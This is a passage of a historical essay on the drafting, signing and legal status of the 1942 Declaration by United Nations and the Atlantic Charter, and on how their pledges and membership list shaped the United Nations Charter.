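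Roosevelt told his Cabinet on 2 January that the text had first read "freedom of religion", and that Litvinov had objected but agreed when Roosevelt changed it to "religious freedom". Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, recorded this in his diary. It is a second-hand record of Roosevelt's account of his own success, and it probably simplifies what happened. The draft that Casey sent on 28 December already has "religious freedom", so any change of word order came before Moscow replied. The two phrases mean much the same in English, and Litvinov may have wanted a concession to report to his government.

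### The name, the order of signatures and India

The name of the alliance came last. Casey's text was a "joint declaration" by a list of countries, and so was a later draft with nearly final wording, *A Joint Declaration*, in the British Embassy's files. Roosevelt suggested the name "United Nations", according to the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*. The phrase occurs only in the title of the signed version. The preamble and the pledges refer to "Governments" throughout, so nothing in the text makes the United Nations a body separate from its members.

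The United States proposed the order of the countries. Casey explained that it had put China and the Soviet Union in the first group of four out of regard for their sensitivities and listed the rest alphabetically. China was second in his list and fourth in the final text. The British Cabinet disliked the order because it separated the members of the Commonwealth, which earlier Allied declarations had listed together. Canada preferred the alphabetical order, which was adopted.

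Roosevelt, Churchill, Litvinov and the Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, signed in the president's study on the evening of 1 January. Adolf Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State, received the other 22 representatives the next day. His *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State (Berle)* suggests a fairly informal occasion. The Latin American diplomats came together at 11.30, except for the ambassador of Panama, who was ill and arrived later. The Canadian minister had only his government's authority by telephone, which Berle accepted. The last representative signed at 2.05.

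India, still under British rule, was a late addition. The War Cabinet at first wanted to leave it out, and on 28 December Casey heard that the question was under discussion. Sir Girja Shankar Bajpai signed for "The Government of India", then telephoned to say his instructions were to sign for "India" alone. With his permission, Berle and a colleague erased the extra words. British officials were worried about who could sign for India's princely states, which may explain the change. The corrected signature appears in the Statutes at Large. The result was a little odd, because the Declaration was a pledge by governments and India's government answered to London.

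### What the text says

The table compares the draft that Casey cabled on 28 December with the signed text.

| Subject | Draft of 27–28 December | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| First four countries | United States, China, Britain, Soviet Union | United States, Britain, Soviet Union, China |
| Where to preserve human rights and justice | "not only in their own lands but everywhere" | "in their own lands as well as in other lands" |
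| Second pledge | to cooperate, to "continue the war", and to make no separate peace with "the common enemies or any of them" | to cooperate, and to make no separate peace with "the enemies" |
| Who may join later | nations helping to defeat "the members or adherents of the Tripartite Pact" | nations helping in "the struggle for victory over Hitlerism" |

In the preamble, the signatories describe themselves as "having subscribed to a common program of purposes and principles" contained in the Atlantic Charter. Roosevelt and Churchill had claimed less in August, when they referred to "certain common principles in the national policies" of two countries. China and the nine Latin American signatories had not been parties to the London resolution, so they apparently subscribed to the Charter by signing the Declaration. The drafters did not repeat or amend the Charter's eight points, which saved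 them from renegotiating the points with two dozen governments but also preserved every ambiguity, including the phrase about existing obligations. The British Cabinet regretted that the new text did not mention social security, which entered the Declaration only through the reference to the Charter.

The preamble then states the signatories' belief that only complete victory can protect "life, liberty, independence and religious freedom", along with justice and human rights. It does not commit them to putting the Charter into effect, whereas the smaller group in London had at least stated an intention to do so.

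In the first pledge, each government promised to use its full military or economic resources against those members of the Tripartite Pact (the 1940 alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan) and its adherents "with which such government is at war". Casey explained that this wording accommodated the Soviet Union, which had not declared war on Japan. The United States pledged its resources against all three main Axis powers. The Soviet Union pledged its resources only against Germany and the other countries it was fighting in Europe, so it could remain at peace with Japan without breaking its word.

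In the second pledge, each government promised to cooperate with the other signatories and not to make a separate armistice or peace "with the enemies". It has no limit like the one in the first pledge. The earlier draft referred to "common enemies", and the British objected when the Soviet side had the wording changed. They feared that the new wording could be read as preventing Britain and the United States from making peace with Japan without Soviet consent, while the Soviet Union did not have to treat Japan as an enemy. Casey had noticed that, taken literally, the pledge also meant that nobody could make peace until a signatory such as Haiti or Panama agreed. The Americans admitted this, but were certain that the Latin American republics would follow the United States.

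### Who could join later

State Department officials added the adherence clause on 27 December. It opened the Declaration to other nations "which are, or which may be," giving material help in the war. Existing signatories had no vote on new members, and the clause did not expressly require a declaration of war. By the end of 1944 ten more governments had joined, beginning with Mexico, the Philippine Commonwealth and Ethiopia, according to the United Nations. The last eleven joined in February and March 1945, when governments had to adhere to be invited to the San Francisco conference.

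The word "nations" excluded the Free French, who had taken part in both London conferences. Casey reported that the Americans objected to including them because they were not a government and because admitting them would be a blow to the Vichy regime in France, whose prestige and morale the United States wanted to bolster for as long as possible. The Free French had also embarrassed Washington on 24 December, during the conference, when their forces seized the French islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon off Newfoundland (U.S. State Department, *Conferences at Washington between President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill*). The British wanted to add "or authorities" so that the Free French could at least join later. Hopkins recorded a discussion of the idea on 1 January, but the text did not change.

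On 2 January, on instructions from Sumner Welles, Berle told each signatory how the principal governments understood the clause. Free representatives of conquered peoples who had no actual government could adhere, but presumably only to the "principles" of the Declaration. He reasoned that they were not at war and so could not promise to refrain from a separate peace. This made sense in law if only governments could be at war, but it was strange to say of the Free French, who had troops in the field.

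The State Department announced a few days later that it would receive statements of adherence to the principles from "appropriate authorities which are not governments". The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Way Opened* (1942) dates the announcement to 4 January, while Hansard (1942), the record of the British Parliament, gives 6 January. The Associated Press saw the announcement as an unmistakable invitation to the Free French and thought that anti-Nazi organizations of Germans, Italians and Japanese might be able to use it too.

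De Gaulle objected through his representative in Washington, Adrien Tixier, who said that the general could not adhere on the same footing as a "Free German" movement or King Carol, the former king of Romania, who had no armies and controlled no territory. *Memorandum by Mr. Samuel Reber of the Division of European Affairs* also records Tixier's complaint that the Allies had treated the Free French as equals until the United States entered the war. Tixier asked Washington to acknowledge that de Gaulle's committee controlled strategically important French territories, though he did not expect it to recognize the committee as a government. France adhered on 26 December 1944, two and a half years after the Philippine Commonwealth, which had joined before it was independent.

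### What signing gave a small or exiled government

Signing publicly marked an exiled government as equal in status to the great powers, so these governments cared who else signed. The Norwegian minister told Berle that he felt kindly towards the Danish people but did not think the two governments stood in the same category. He said Norway had chosen to fight and was suffering for it, while the Danish government had declined to resist. Berle pointed out that the Danish government could not have signed anyway, because it was not at war.

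The promise not to make a separate peace probably mattered more. The worst prospect for an occupied country was a compromise in which Britain or the United States stopped fighting while German troops stayed in place. Both had now promised every signatory not to make such a settlement alone.

Signing did not give the smaller allies a share in running the war. On 23 December the Polish ambassador had asked Hopkins for "visible proof" of close collaboration and for a Polish part in planning. The Supreme War Council, where he might have sought that part, never got beyond drafts at the conference. The Netherlands had large possessions in the path of the Japanese advance, and in January van Kleffens regretted its limited role in the new Pacific command. Oscar Cox, a lawyer in the Lend-Lease administration, objected to treating smaller allies as "protégés" when allocating military equipment, and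 on 12 January he proposed a United Nations Supply Council. But two days later Roosevelt and Churchill approved Anglo-American arrangements for munitions, raw materials and shipping.

A signatory could also appeal to the Charter later, though this had limits. When the Polish ambassador signed, he drew Berle's attention to his government's declaration of 24 September, most likely Raczyński's statement about frontiers. Berle said he was glad to take note of it, which did not commit the United States to anything. In a 1943 message on Poland, the U.S. State Department wrote that the country's re-establishment was "implicit" in the third point of the Charter and in the Declaration. That supported Poland's claim to be restored as a state but did not settle its frontiers.

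## Were the governments legally bound?

The Declaration by United Nations probably legally bound its signatories, but only in how they fought the war. The Atlantic Charter imposed no legal duty. A government that stayed out of the postwar organization would have violated neither document.

### The missing original

Churchill told the House of Commons on 9 September 1941 that the Charter was "signed by President Roosevelt and myself" (*Dokumente über die gegnerischen Kriegsziele*). Roosevelt contradicted him at a press conference on 19 December 1944. When a reporter asked whether Churchill had signed the Charter, Roosevelt replied that nobody had (Roosevelt 1944, *Excerpts from the Press Conference*). As far as he knew, neither government had a copy, and the nearest thing to one was whatever the radio operators on the two warships had kept. He described the Charter as a scribbled text, with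 corrections in several people's handwriting, that aides had sent off.

Reporters reminded Roosevelt that the White House release had described the statement as signed. He said that some signed documents would probably turn up, then added that the Charter "was signed in substance". He regretted the lack of a formal document only for the sake of sightseers in Washington.

Roosevelt was certain that governments had signed the 1942 Declaration, though he remembered some of the signing as comical. When Brazil joined, he gave a speech and invited the ambassador to sign, but the document was in a State Department safe and the man who knew the combination was in Bethesda. Roosevelt instead wrote a sentence of adherence by hand, using a pen borrowed from the Mexican ambassador.

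International lawyers care little about an agreement's form or title, so the missing signatures do not settle the legal question. Myers (1957), in *The Names and Scope of Treaties*, found about three dozen words in use for binding instruments and reported that writers since Grotius had given the names little legal significance. A better indication is that Roosevelt quoted the Charter to Congress on 21 August 1941 only "for the information of the Congress and for the record" and did not ask for a vote. The FDR Library's *Atlantic Conference* slightly overstates the point in calling the Charter "not an official document", since both governments printed it in official series.

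### Publication and registration

Britain first published the Charter in 1941 as a parliamentary paper in its Country Series, not its Treaty Series. The Charter appeared in the Treaty Series only in 1942, when the Foreign Office printed it after the Declaration by United Nations as a "related document". Its entry in a database of British treaties, UK Parliament's *Declaration of Principles*, lists Britain and the United States as parties but gives no date of signature or entry into force.

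Britain also registered the Declaration with the League of Nations, according to Myers. Tractatenblad's *Verklaring der Verenigde Volkeren* (1951), from the official Dutch treaty series, gives the date as 29 October 1942 and the registration number as 4817. Article 18 of the League's Covenant required members to register every "treaty or international engagement" and made none binding until registered. Britain was therefore treating the Declaration as such an engagement. The Tractatenblad gives 1 January 1942 as the date the Declaration entered into force and mentions no ratifications.

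The American Statutes at Large prints both documents and lists all the signatories of the Declaration, but none for the Charter. Myers calls the Declaration "the alliance of the second World War" and classifies it, for the United States, as an executive agreement of the president.

None of this is conclusive. The State Department published the Yalta agreement of 1945 in the Executive Agreement Series too, as number 498, but in 1956 it told Japan that the agreement was simply a statement of common purposes and had no legal effect in transferring territory. The international lawyer Oscar Schachter gives this example in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law. He counts publication and registration as relevant but not decisive evidence of what governments intended. Registration with the League is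 probably better evidence than publication, although only one of the 26 signatories registered the Declaration.

### What lawyers said

The usual test is whether the parties intended to create legal rights and obligations. Governments seldom state their intention outright, so lawyers infer it from the wording and the circumstances. When the intention is uncertain, Schachter considers it reasonable to take vague language and mere declarations of purpose as signs that the parties wanted to avoid legal effect. By this standard, the Charter was clearly not meant to be legally binding, because it is worded in terms of desires, hopes and beliefs.

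The Declaration is a harder case. It is also short and general, but many binding treaties are vague. Schachter cites a 1956 report to the UN's International Law Commission by Gerald Fitzmaurice, who found it difficult to deny that an alliance was a treaty even if it established only "a bare relationship" and left the consequences implied. This describes the Declaration rather well. Its operative sentences also begin "Each Government pledges itself", which is the language of obligation.

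The officials who negotiated the text behaved as if it would bind them. Casey and the British objected to the wording of the ban on a separate peace. They would have had little reason to object if everyone had regarded the promise as rhetoric. They might, however, have feared political embarrassment more than a legal claim, so their objections are evidence, but not proof, that they intended the text to be binding.

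Lawyers also disagreed about the other wartime texts. The American Herbert Briggs suggested in 1946 that the Yalta agreement on the Far East might be only a personal agreement among the three leaders. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading British authority, wrote in 1948 that the Yalta and Potsdam agreements contained definite rules of conduct that might be legally binding.

The Soviet Union later claimed that even the Charter had legal force. At the 1969 Vienna conference on the law of treaties, Switzerland proposed an amendment to exclude "political declarations and gentlemen's agreements" from the new convention. The Soviet representative opposed it, arguing that the Atlantic Charter, Yalta and Potsdam provided for "rights and obligations". The conference did not adopt the amendment, presumably because most delegates thought the convention already excluded nonbinding texts. The Soviet argument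 is weak for the Charter. Maisky had accepted its principles in 1941 with a broad qualification about their application, and in 1969 the Soviet government had a clear interest in defending the Yalta and Potsdam settlements.

### What a government would have had to break

The two texts together contain promises about the war, principles for the peace and a passing reference to a future security system, and these differ in legal effect.

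| Subject | Where it appears | Legal effect | What would have been a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting the war | the two numbered pledges of the Declaration | probably binding | holding back resources from the fight against a declared enemy, or making a separate peace |
| Principles for the peace | the Charter, and the Declaration's preamble by reference | political commitment | nothing that would give another government a legal claim |
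| A postwar organization | neither text; the Charter mentions only a "system of general security" | none | nothing |

The Declaration's pledges applied to the war and lost most of their purpose when it ended. A signatory that made its own armistice with Germany in 1943 would have broken the Declaration. The other signatories could have accused it of violating an international agreement, but the Declaration gave them no court or procedure for pursuing the matter.

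The preamble is weaker, because lawyers use a preamble mainly to interpret the clauses that follow it. It could not turn the Charter's hopes into duties, since subscribing to a hope does not create an obligation to fulfill it. Several of the eight points are also statements about Britain and the United States alone. When Norway or Cuba subscribed to the first point, for example, it endorsed those two countries' renunciation of territorial gains and had to infer that the same standard applied to itself.

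In the second pledge, each government promised "to cooperate with the Governments signatory hereto". The natural reading is cooperation against the enemy, because the same sentence goes on to ban a separate armistice or peace, and in the December draft the words between the promise and the ban were about continuing the war. The pledge is still probably the best basis for arguing that the signatories had a duty to join the postwar organization. It has no time limit, and read with the Charter's reference to a permanent system of general security, it might seem to require cooperation in building one. Even on the widest reading, a government could cooperate with its allies without accepting membership, dues or the decisions of a council.

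The signatories had not even bound themselves to create a joint body for the war. *Memoranda by Mr. Savage* reports that when Roosevelt postponed the Supreme War Council, he told Hull that he preferred to cooperate region by region for the time being. Britain and the United States instead established the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of their own commanders.

A signatory that refused to join a postwar organization would have breached no clause of the Atlantic Charter or the Declaration by United Nations. It would have disappointed its allies and, if it had praised the Charter in public, would have been expected to explain its refusal. A legal duty of membership required a new treaty.

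### Why governments choose informal texts

In a 1991 article, the political scientist Charles Lipson gives four main reasons why governments make informal international agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to change the terms later, or to agree quickly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), add that informal commitments can help governments deal with uncertainty by letting them learn how an arrangement works before accepting stricter obligations.

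Abbott and Snidal use "hard law" for commitments that are legally binding, precise, and backed by a third party with authority to interpret or apply them. "Soft law" is weaker in one or more of these respects. The Charter was weak in all three. The Declaration is a mixed case, because its war pledges were probably binding and fairly precise, but no third party had authority over them. Roosevelt also concluded it without the Senate, which made it informal in the American constitutional sense.

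Speed mattered for both documents. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the Charter two days after the first known draft, and the Declaration took eighteen days from the first State Department draft to the first signatures. If the Declaration was binding, a government can evidently make a legal commitment quickly. The president saved time mainly by avoiding the Senate, which he could do with either a binding executive agreement or a press release.

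The wish to avoid ratification explains more about the Charter. In August 1941, a treaty on the shape of the peace would have had to go to the Senate. Roosevelt feared the reaction even to the words "international organization", so he is unlikely to have risked a vote on joining one. He published a statement of policy instead, which established a public link with Britain without giving opponents a treaty to reject.

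The Declaration was less of a risk. *International Executive Agreements*, a law-review article on the president's powers, describes the treaty clause of the US Constitution as a permissive grant that does not prevent the president from making other kinds of agreement. Congress's declarations of war in December had already pledged "all of the resources of the country" to victory, so Roosevelt's promise of full resources added little. His promise not to make a separate peace went further, but it concerned the conduct of a war that he commanded. He might well have won a Senate vote in January 1942, but it would have taken time, and senators could have used the preamble to reopen the argument about the peace.

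Lipson's point about changing the terms largely applies to the Charter too. The two governments never renegotiated the text, because they could reinterpret it instead. On the day of publication, Secretary Hull called the principles "universal in their practical application". Less than four weeks later, Churchill told the Commons that neither party to an agreed statement should put "special strained interpretations" on it without consulting the other. He then explained that he and Roosevelt had been thinking mainly of Europe under Nazi rule, and that the Charter did not qualify British policy on the empire. The same day, the prime minister of Northern Ireland said he completely agreed with the Charter, particularly its rule against territorial changes without consent. Jack Beattie, a Labour member who also approved of the text, thought its third point favoured a united Ireland, but the prime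 minister "entirely" disagreed.

The war pledges left less room for this, which is why the negotiators argued about their wording beforehand.

Roosevelt and Churchill wanted as much publicity as possible for the Charter, as the Allies later did for the Declaration. They made a very conspicuous political commitment on the peace but avoided a formal one, and a desire to avoid a visible pledge explains almost nothing about that choice.

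The evidence is mixed on whether the Charter helped the governments learn before committing. Churchill told the Commons that he had previously opposed any statement of peace aims because "conditions and associations at the end of the war are unforeseeable", which is the uncertainty Abbott and Snidal have in mind. A binding agreement in August 1941 might also have committed the two governments to Roosevelt's Anglo-American police force, before American planners turned to a universal organization. But the Charter had no arrangement for testing anything or reviewing the results. Roosevelt and Churchill postponed the decision, and the learning happened outside the Charter.

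American presidents have since used informal texts much more. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) that executive agreements had replaced treaties for decades, and that nonbinding agreements are now increasingly overshadowing both. Nonbinding agreements are attractive partly because they receive less scrutiny. A 1972 law required the Secretary of State to send Congress all international agreements other than treaties within sixty days of their entry into force. Schachter notes that the State Department did not count documents with only "political or moral weight" as international agreements.

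### How a nonbinding text can still constrain a government

According to Schachter, the lack of a legal claim does not entitle the parties to a nonbinding agreement to act as if it did not exist. In 1908 Japan agreed to restrict the emigration of labourers to the United States, on the understanding that the Americans would not pass laws discriminating against Japanese immigrants. The two governments probably did not consider the arrangement legally binding, but they observed it until Congress passed a discriminatory immigration law in 1924.

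An arrangement like this works through reputation and reciprocity. Each government had something to lose if the other stopped cooperating, and each could tell whether the other was keeping its word. Neither condition held for the Charter. Most of its principles concerned a peace that had not begun, and some were worded only as hopes, so it was difficult to show that a government had broken them.

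Schachter adds that a nonbinding agreement can have indirect legal consequences. For example, governments have sometimes agreed informally on how to distribute seats in an international body. If one of them later challenged an election held on that basis, the body might reasonably rule that that government could not contest a result it had led the others to rely on. This principle, called estoppel, requires specific conduct and specific reliance, so it would be hard to apply to a general statement about freedom from want.

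The Charter constrained the governments that issued it mainly by giving other people an argument. Beattie could ask Northern Ireland's government whether it accepted the third point, and the prime minister could hardly reject it in wartime. Exiled governments and colonial politicians could use the Charter in the same way. They could not force a government to comply, but they could make it explain in public why a principle did not apply to them.

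Roosevelt experienced this at his own press conference. After he explained that there was no signed document, a reporter told him that, signed or not, he had "promulgated and stood for it" and still did. Roosevelt answered with another remark about the radio operator. Three days later, according to the New Zealand Press Association, another reporter told him that some critics thought the Charter was slipping away. This time he said that its objectives were as valid as in 1941. He added that people did not live up to all of the Ten Commandments either, but that the commandments were still pretty good objectives.

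## How did planners use the two declarations when they built the institutions?

Planners took phrases from the Atlantic Charter and a membership list from the Declaration by United Nations. The list had more practical effect. Of the 50 delegations at the San Francisco conference in 1945, 46 represented countries that had signed the Declaration. The UN Charter names the Declaration in its article on original members but does not mention the Atlantic Charter.

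### The lend-lease agreement of February 1942

On 23 February, less than eight weeks after the first governments signed the Declaration, Britain and the United States put the Charter's economic aims into a binding agreement. Acting Secretary of State Sumner Welles and Lord Halifax signed it in Washington. The *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1942) committed the United States to keep sending supplies, and Britain to return any that were left after the emergency if the president thought them useful. The two governments put off deciding what else Britain owed until they knew how much aid it had received.

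Article VII limited the terms of that future settlement. They were "not to burden commerce" between the two countries. They also had to provide for "agreed action" to expand production, employment and trade, eliminate "all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce", lower tariffs and, in general, attain "all the economic objectives" of the Atlantic Charter. In effect, Britain would cooperate on postwar trade in return for some of its supplies.

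Six months earlier, Churchill had removed the words "without discrimination" from the draft of the Charter and added the proviso about existing obligations. Welles, who had argued against him, now signed a text that mentioned discrimination and did not repeat the proviso. The British could still argue that the proviso applied, since Article VII adopted the Charter's objectives unchanged. The word "agreed" protected them better, because it let them turn down any particular measure. But both governments had accepted a duty to begin conversations "at an early convenient date". Refusing to talk would have breached the agreement, and nothing in the Charter's point on trade was as definite. British and American officials held the main round of talks in Washington in the autumn of 1943.

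The British press saw the connection with the Charter at once. Four days after the signing, The Spectator's *Applying the Atlantic Charter* (1942) noted that the two governments had postponed the final decision on the "benefits" due to the United States.

Other allies soon accepted the same clause. According to the *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*, the British and Soviet agreements were identical to those with Belgium, Poland, the Netherlands, Greece, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Yugoslavia. Australia and New Zealand accepted the same principles, and Canada accepted those of Article VII in an exchange of notes in November 1942. But the Soviet text, Seventeen Moments' *Lend-Lease Agreement*, adds that the Soviet government had adhered to the Charter's "basic principles" on 24 September 1941. Maisky accepted them in London that day with his reservation about the circumstances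 of particular countries, which the added statement omits.

### The provisional council of August 1943

By the summer of 1943 the State Department was looking for a way to start a permanent world organization during the war. Leo Pasvolsky, an economist who directed much of the department's postwar planning, had prepared a two-step plan. The four main powers would issue a joint declaration, and all the United Nations would then ratify a protocol setting up a provisional council. Welles sent Roosevelt drafts of both on 11 August in *The Acting Secretary of State to the President*.

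The protocol cited both wartime texts. Its stated purpose was to put the Charter's principles into "immediate and practical effect", and it based the council on the parties to the 1942 Declaration and the nations "associated" with them. The associated nations had not signed, but they had helped the Allies or at least broken with the Axis. The council would have eleven members. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would each appoint one, and regional groups of states would elect the other seven. Decisions required two-thirds of the members present, including all four great-power appointees unless one of the four powers announced beforehand that it would abstain.

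The drafters gave the council two main tasks in the same article. It would draw up a plan for the permanent organization. It would also keep the peace "pending the establishment of a wider and permanent system of general security", taking over in each region once the military authorities there were ready to hand over. The quoted words come from the eighth point of the Atlantic Charter, where they set how long aggressors would stay disarmed. The planners used them in the protocol to set how long an international council would be responsible for security. Roosevelt had told Churchill in 1941 that Britain and the United States should police that interval themselves.

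The protocol was the most literal reuse of the Charter's security language. It would have been a treaty, effective once twenty states, including the four great powers, had ratified it. Roosevelt asked for a shorter version, but the governments never adopted either one, so no institution resulted.

### The Moscow Declaration of October 1943

Pasvolsky described the four powers' draft declaration to Roosevelt as "an extension of the pledges" that the same governments had made in January 1942. His wording is some evidence that the 1942 pledge to cooperate did not legally oblige the four powers to build a postwar organization. If it had, there would have been less need to extend it.

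Hull, Eden, the Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov and the Chinese ambassador Foo Ping-sheung signed the declaration in Moscow on 30 October 1943. It began with their determination to continue the war "in accordance with the Declaration by United Nations" and did not name the Atlantic Charter. In the fourth paragraph they recognized the need to establish a "general international organization" at the earliest practicable date, open to all peace-loving states, large and small. No group of great powers had promised this before. Roosevelt had refused even the word "organization" in August 1941, but his Secretary of State now signed a declaration that used it.

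The United Nations yearbook prints the signed text, and a comparison with the August draft shows how much the four governments weakened it.

- In the draft, they would "consult and act jointly" to maintain peace until a security system began. In Moscow they promised to consult "with a view to joint action".
- They dropped a technical commission that would have advised them on military forces.
- The draft allowed them to use troops in other countries only after "joint consultation and agreement". The signed text requires consultation but not agreement, a difference that mattered to any country the Soviet army was about to enter.

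By contrast, one change brought the word order into line with the Charter's. The draft's "a general system of security" became "a system of general security" in the signed text. Someone may have checked the wording against the Charter, or the match may be chance.

When officials of the four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, they relied on the Moscow Declaration more than on the Atlantic Charter or the 1942 Declaration. They proposed that the four powers consult under the Moscow Declaration's fifth paragraph until the new Security Council had forces available. The provision survived, with France added, as Article 106 of the UN Charter. They also proposed calling the organization "The United Nations", but their proposals omitted self-determination, the best-known idea in the Atlantic Charter.

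### How signature became a condition of entry

In 1943 countries could take part in planning the peace without signing the 1942 Declaration. The annex to the draft protocol lists eleven states that had not signed, among them Chile, Egypt and Iceland, and gives them a share in electing the council. When 44 nations founded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration that November, only 33 governments had signed the Declaration. The parties to the relief agreement described themselves as "United Nations" or as "associated" with them. Delegates at the food conference in Hot Springs, Virginia, had already borrowed from the Atlantic Charter when they declared that "freedom from want of food" was achievable. The 1944 monetary conference at Bretton Woods also used the name "United Nations".

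At Yalta in February 1945, Edward Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull as Secretary of State, recalled considerable talk at Dumbarton Oaks of also inviting the associated nations to the founding conference. But he told the other foreign ministers that it would be best to invite only countries that had signed the Declaration and declared war. TimeGhost's *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, on an internet forum, reproduces the minute.

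The three leaders' decision was slightly more generous. Under the *Protocol of Proceedings of Crimea Conference* (1945), invitations would go to the United Nations "as they existed on 8 Feb., 1945", and to any associated nation that declared war on the common enemy by 1 March. For this purpose, the associated nations were Turkey and eight other countries. The U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Caffery)* (1945) lists the eight in a footnote: Chile, Ecuador, Egypt, Iceland, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela.

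The Yalta text does not expressly require the latecomers to sign the Declaration, but the governments issuing the invitations treated signing as a requirement. According to the United Nations yearbook, states qualified by signing the Declaration and declaring war on "Germany or Japan". Some summaries have "Germany and Japan", which cannot be right, because the Soviet Union helped issue the invitations while still at peace with Japan.

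The deadline worked quickly. Only Liberia and France had joined the Declaration in the whole of 1944. In 1945 eleven countries joined in just over three weeks:

- Ecuador on 7 February
- Peru on 11 February
- Chile and Paraguay on 12 February
- Venezuela on 16 February
- Uruguay on 23 February
- Turkey on 24 February
- Egypt on 27 February
- Saudi Arabia, Syria and Lebanon on 1 March

Ecuador joined the day before the first cut-off date, and several of the others acted before the Yalta communiqué appeared in the newspapers. American diplomats had probably warned them. The U.S. State Department's list of conference papers includes extracts from Stettinius's diary for January, in which he worried that the six Latin American countries would miss the start of the conference unless they qualified.

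The rule was applied unevenly. Saudi Arabia, Syria and Lebanon were not on the Yalta list, but Washington accepted a British proposal to invite Saudi Arabia and then asked whether Moscow agreed to its adherence. Iceland was on the list, but the State Department told its government on 23 February that it had to qualify in the same way as everyone else. Iceland did not qualify and had to apply as a new member in 1946. The San Francisco conference also admitted four countries that had never signed the Declaration: Argentina and the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine on 30 April, and newly liberated Denmark in June.

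The governments that joined in February 1945 signed the Declaration to gain admission to the San Francisco conference. They pledged their full resources to a war in Europe that ended ten weeks later, and they subscribed to the principles of the Atlantic Charter because the Declaration's preamble required it. Nobody seems to have asked them how they understood the Charter's third point, on the right of peoples to choose their form of government.

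### Poland and Article 3

Poland had signed the Declaration in January 1942, so it met the Yalta test, but by 1945 two governments claimed to represent it. Britain and the United States still recognized the government in exile in London, while the Soviet Union recognized a provisional government in Warsaw that it had helped set up. The conference sponsors withheld Poland's invitation until the Poles had formed a joint government.

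Both sides objected. The Soviet embassy asked on 9 March and again on 22 March that the Warsaw government be invited. On 11 March Jan Ciechanowski, the London government's ambassador in Washington, asserted its right to attend. The sponsors invited neither government. On 27 April, two days after the conference opened without Poland, the delegates passed a resolution expressing sympathy with the Polish people and the hope that Polish representatives could come as soon as possible. The new government took office only at the end of June, after the other delegations had signed the UN Charter.

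Article 3 of the UN Charter solved the problem by giving states two ways to become original members. A state could have taken part in the San Francisco conference or have "previously signed the Declaration by United Nations", and in either case it had to sign and ratify the UN Charter. Poland was the only state that needed the second way, because all the other signatories of the Declaration were at San Francisco. It signed the UN Charter in October 1945, in time for the American protocol of 24 October, which brought the treaty into force and recorded 51 signatories.

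Article 3 made Poland an original member, so it did not have to apply for admission. A country that applied later needed a recommendation from the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it, and then a vote in the General Assembly. The organization also had to judge the country peace-loving, and able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership. The great powers had argued so bitterly about Poland that its application could easily have failed or become a bargaining counter.

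The drafting committee had another reason for defining original members by what they had already done. Its report, quoted in the United Nations yearbook, mentions that participants which "properly speaking, are not States" feared they might otherwise be refused membership. The report does not name them, but India and the Philippine Commonwealth, neither yet independent, fit the description.

The Polish government that signed in 1942 had hoped to protect its own standing among the Allies, but it gained nothing from Article 3. Britain and the United States withdrew recognition from it in July 1945, and the government that replaced it used the signature to enter the organization. Although the Declaration was a pledge by "Governments", Article 3 refers to "states", and a state keeps its treaty rights when its government changes.

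### What survived of the eight points

The table sets each point of the Atlantic Charter beside the nearest provision of the UN Charter.

| Atlantic Charter | UN Charter | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No territorial or other gains for the United States and Britain | Article 2(4): no force against the "territorial integrity" of any state | Changed: the rule covers every member, but it concerns force rather than gains |
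| 2. No territorial changes without consent | Article 76(b): "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned" | Phrase kept, but only for the political future of trust territories |
| 3. Choice of government; self-government restored | Articles 1(2) and 55: "self-determination of peoples"; Article 73: self-government in dependent territories | Principle kept in general terms; restoration dropped |
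| 4. Equal access to trade and raw materials | Article 76(d): equal commercial treatment in trust territories | Dropped as a general aim |
| 5. Economic collaboration, labour standards and social security | Article 55(a): living standards, full employment, economic and social progress | Kept and widened, with an Economic and Social Council to work on it |
| 6. A secure peace, with freedom from fear and want | Preamble and Article 1(1): international peace and security | Aim kept; "fear and want" dropped |
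| 7. Freedom to cross the seas | None; Articles 41 and 42 permit the Security Council to cut sea communications and order blockades | Dropped |
| 8. Abandonment of force, disarmament, a security system | Article 2(4), Chapter VII, and Articles 11 and 26 on armaments | Kept, and changed from beliefs into duties and powers |

The eighth point gained the most legal force. Roosevelt and Churchill had said only that they "believe" nations must give up using force. Under the UN Charter, members undertake not to use or threaten force against one another, and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. At San Francisco, small states insisted on adding the words about territorial integrity and political independence to the ban on force.

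Self-determination returned late, on 5 May 1945, when the four sponsoring governments proposed joint amendments that based friendly relations among nations on respect for "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". The resulting Article 1(2) of the UN Charter is more abstract than the third point of the Atlantic Charter, which stated a right of all peoples to choose their form of government. Article 1(2) instead makes respect for a principle one of the organization's purposes.

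Planners borrowed most clearly from the Atlantic Charter in the rules for trust territories, mostly former German colonies, which member states would administer under UN supervision. Commander Harold Stassen negotiated the subject for the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that he told his delegation on 9 June that the five great powers had agreed on "the language of the Atlantic Charter with respect to self-determination". The conference committee approved the text the same evening that the powers agreed on it. Article 76 of the UN Charter uses the phrase "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned", which comes from the Atlantic Charter's second point, on moving frontiers. In Article 76, those wishes help to determine whether a territory should advance towards self-government or independence,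 subject to the terms of each trusteeship agreement.

The loss of the fourth point, on trade, mattered less than it seems to because governments were negotiating about trade elsewhere, partly under Article VII of the lend-lease agreements. Freedom of the seas had no such separate negotiations, and an organization that could order a blockade could hardly promise everyone passage "without hindrance".

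### Did the declarations cause any of this?

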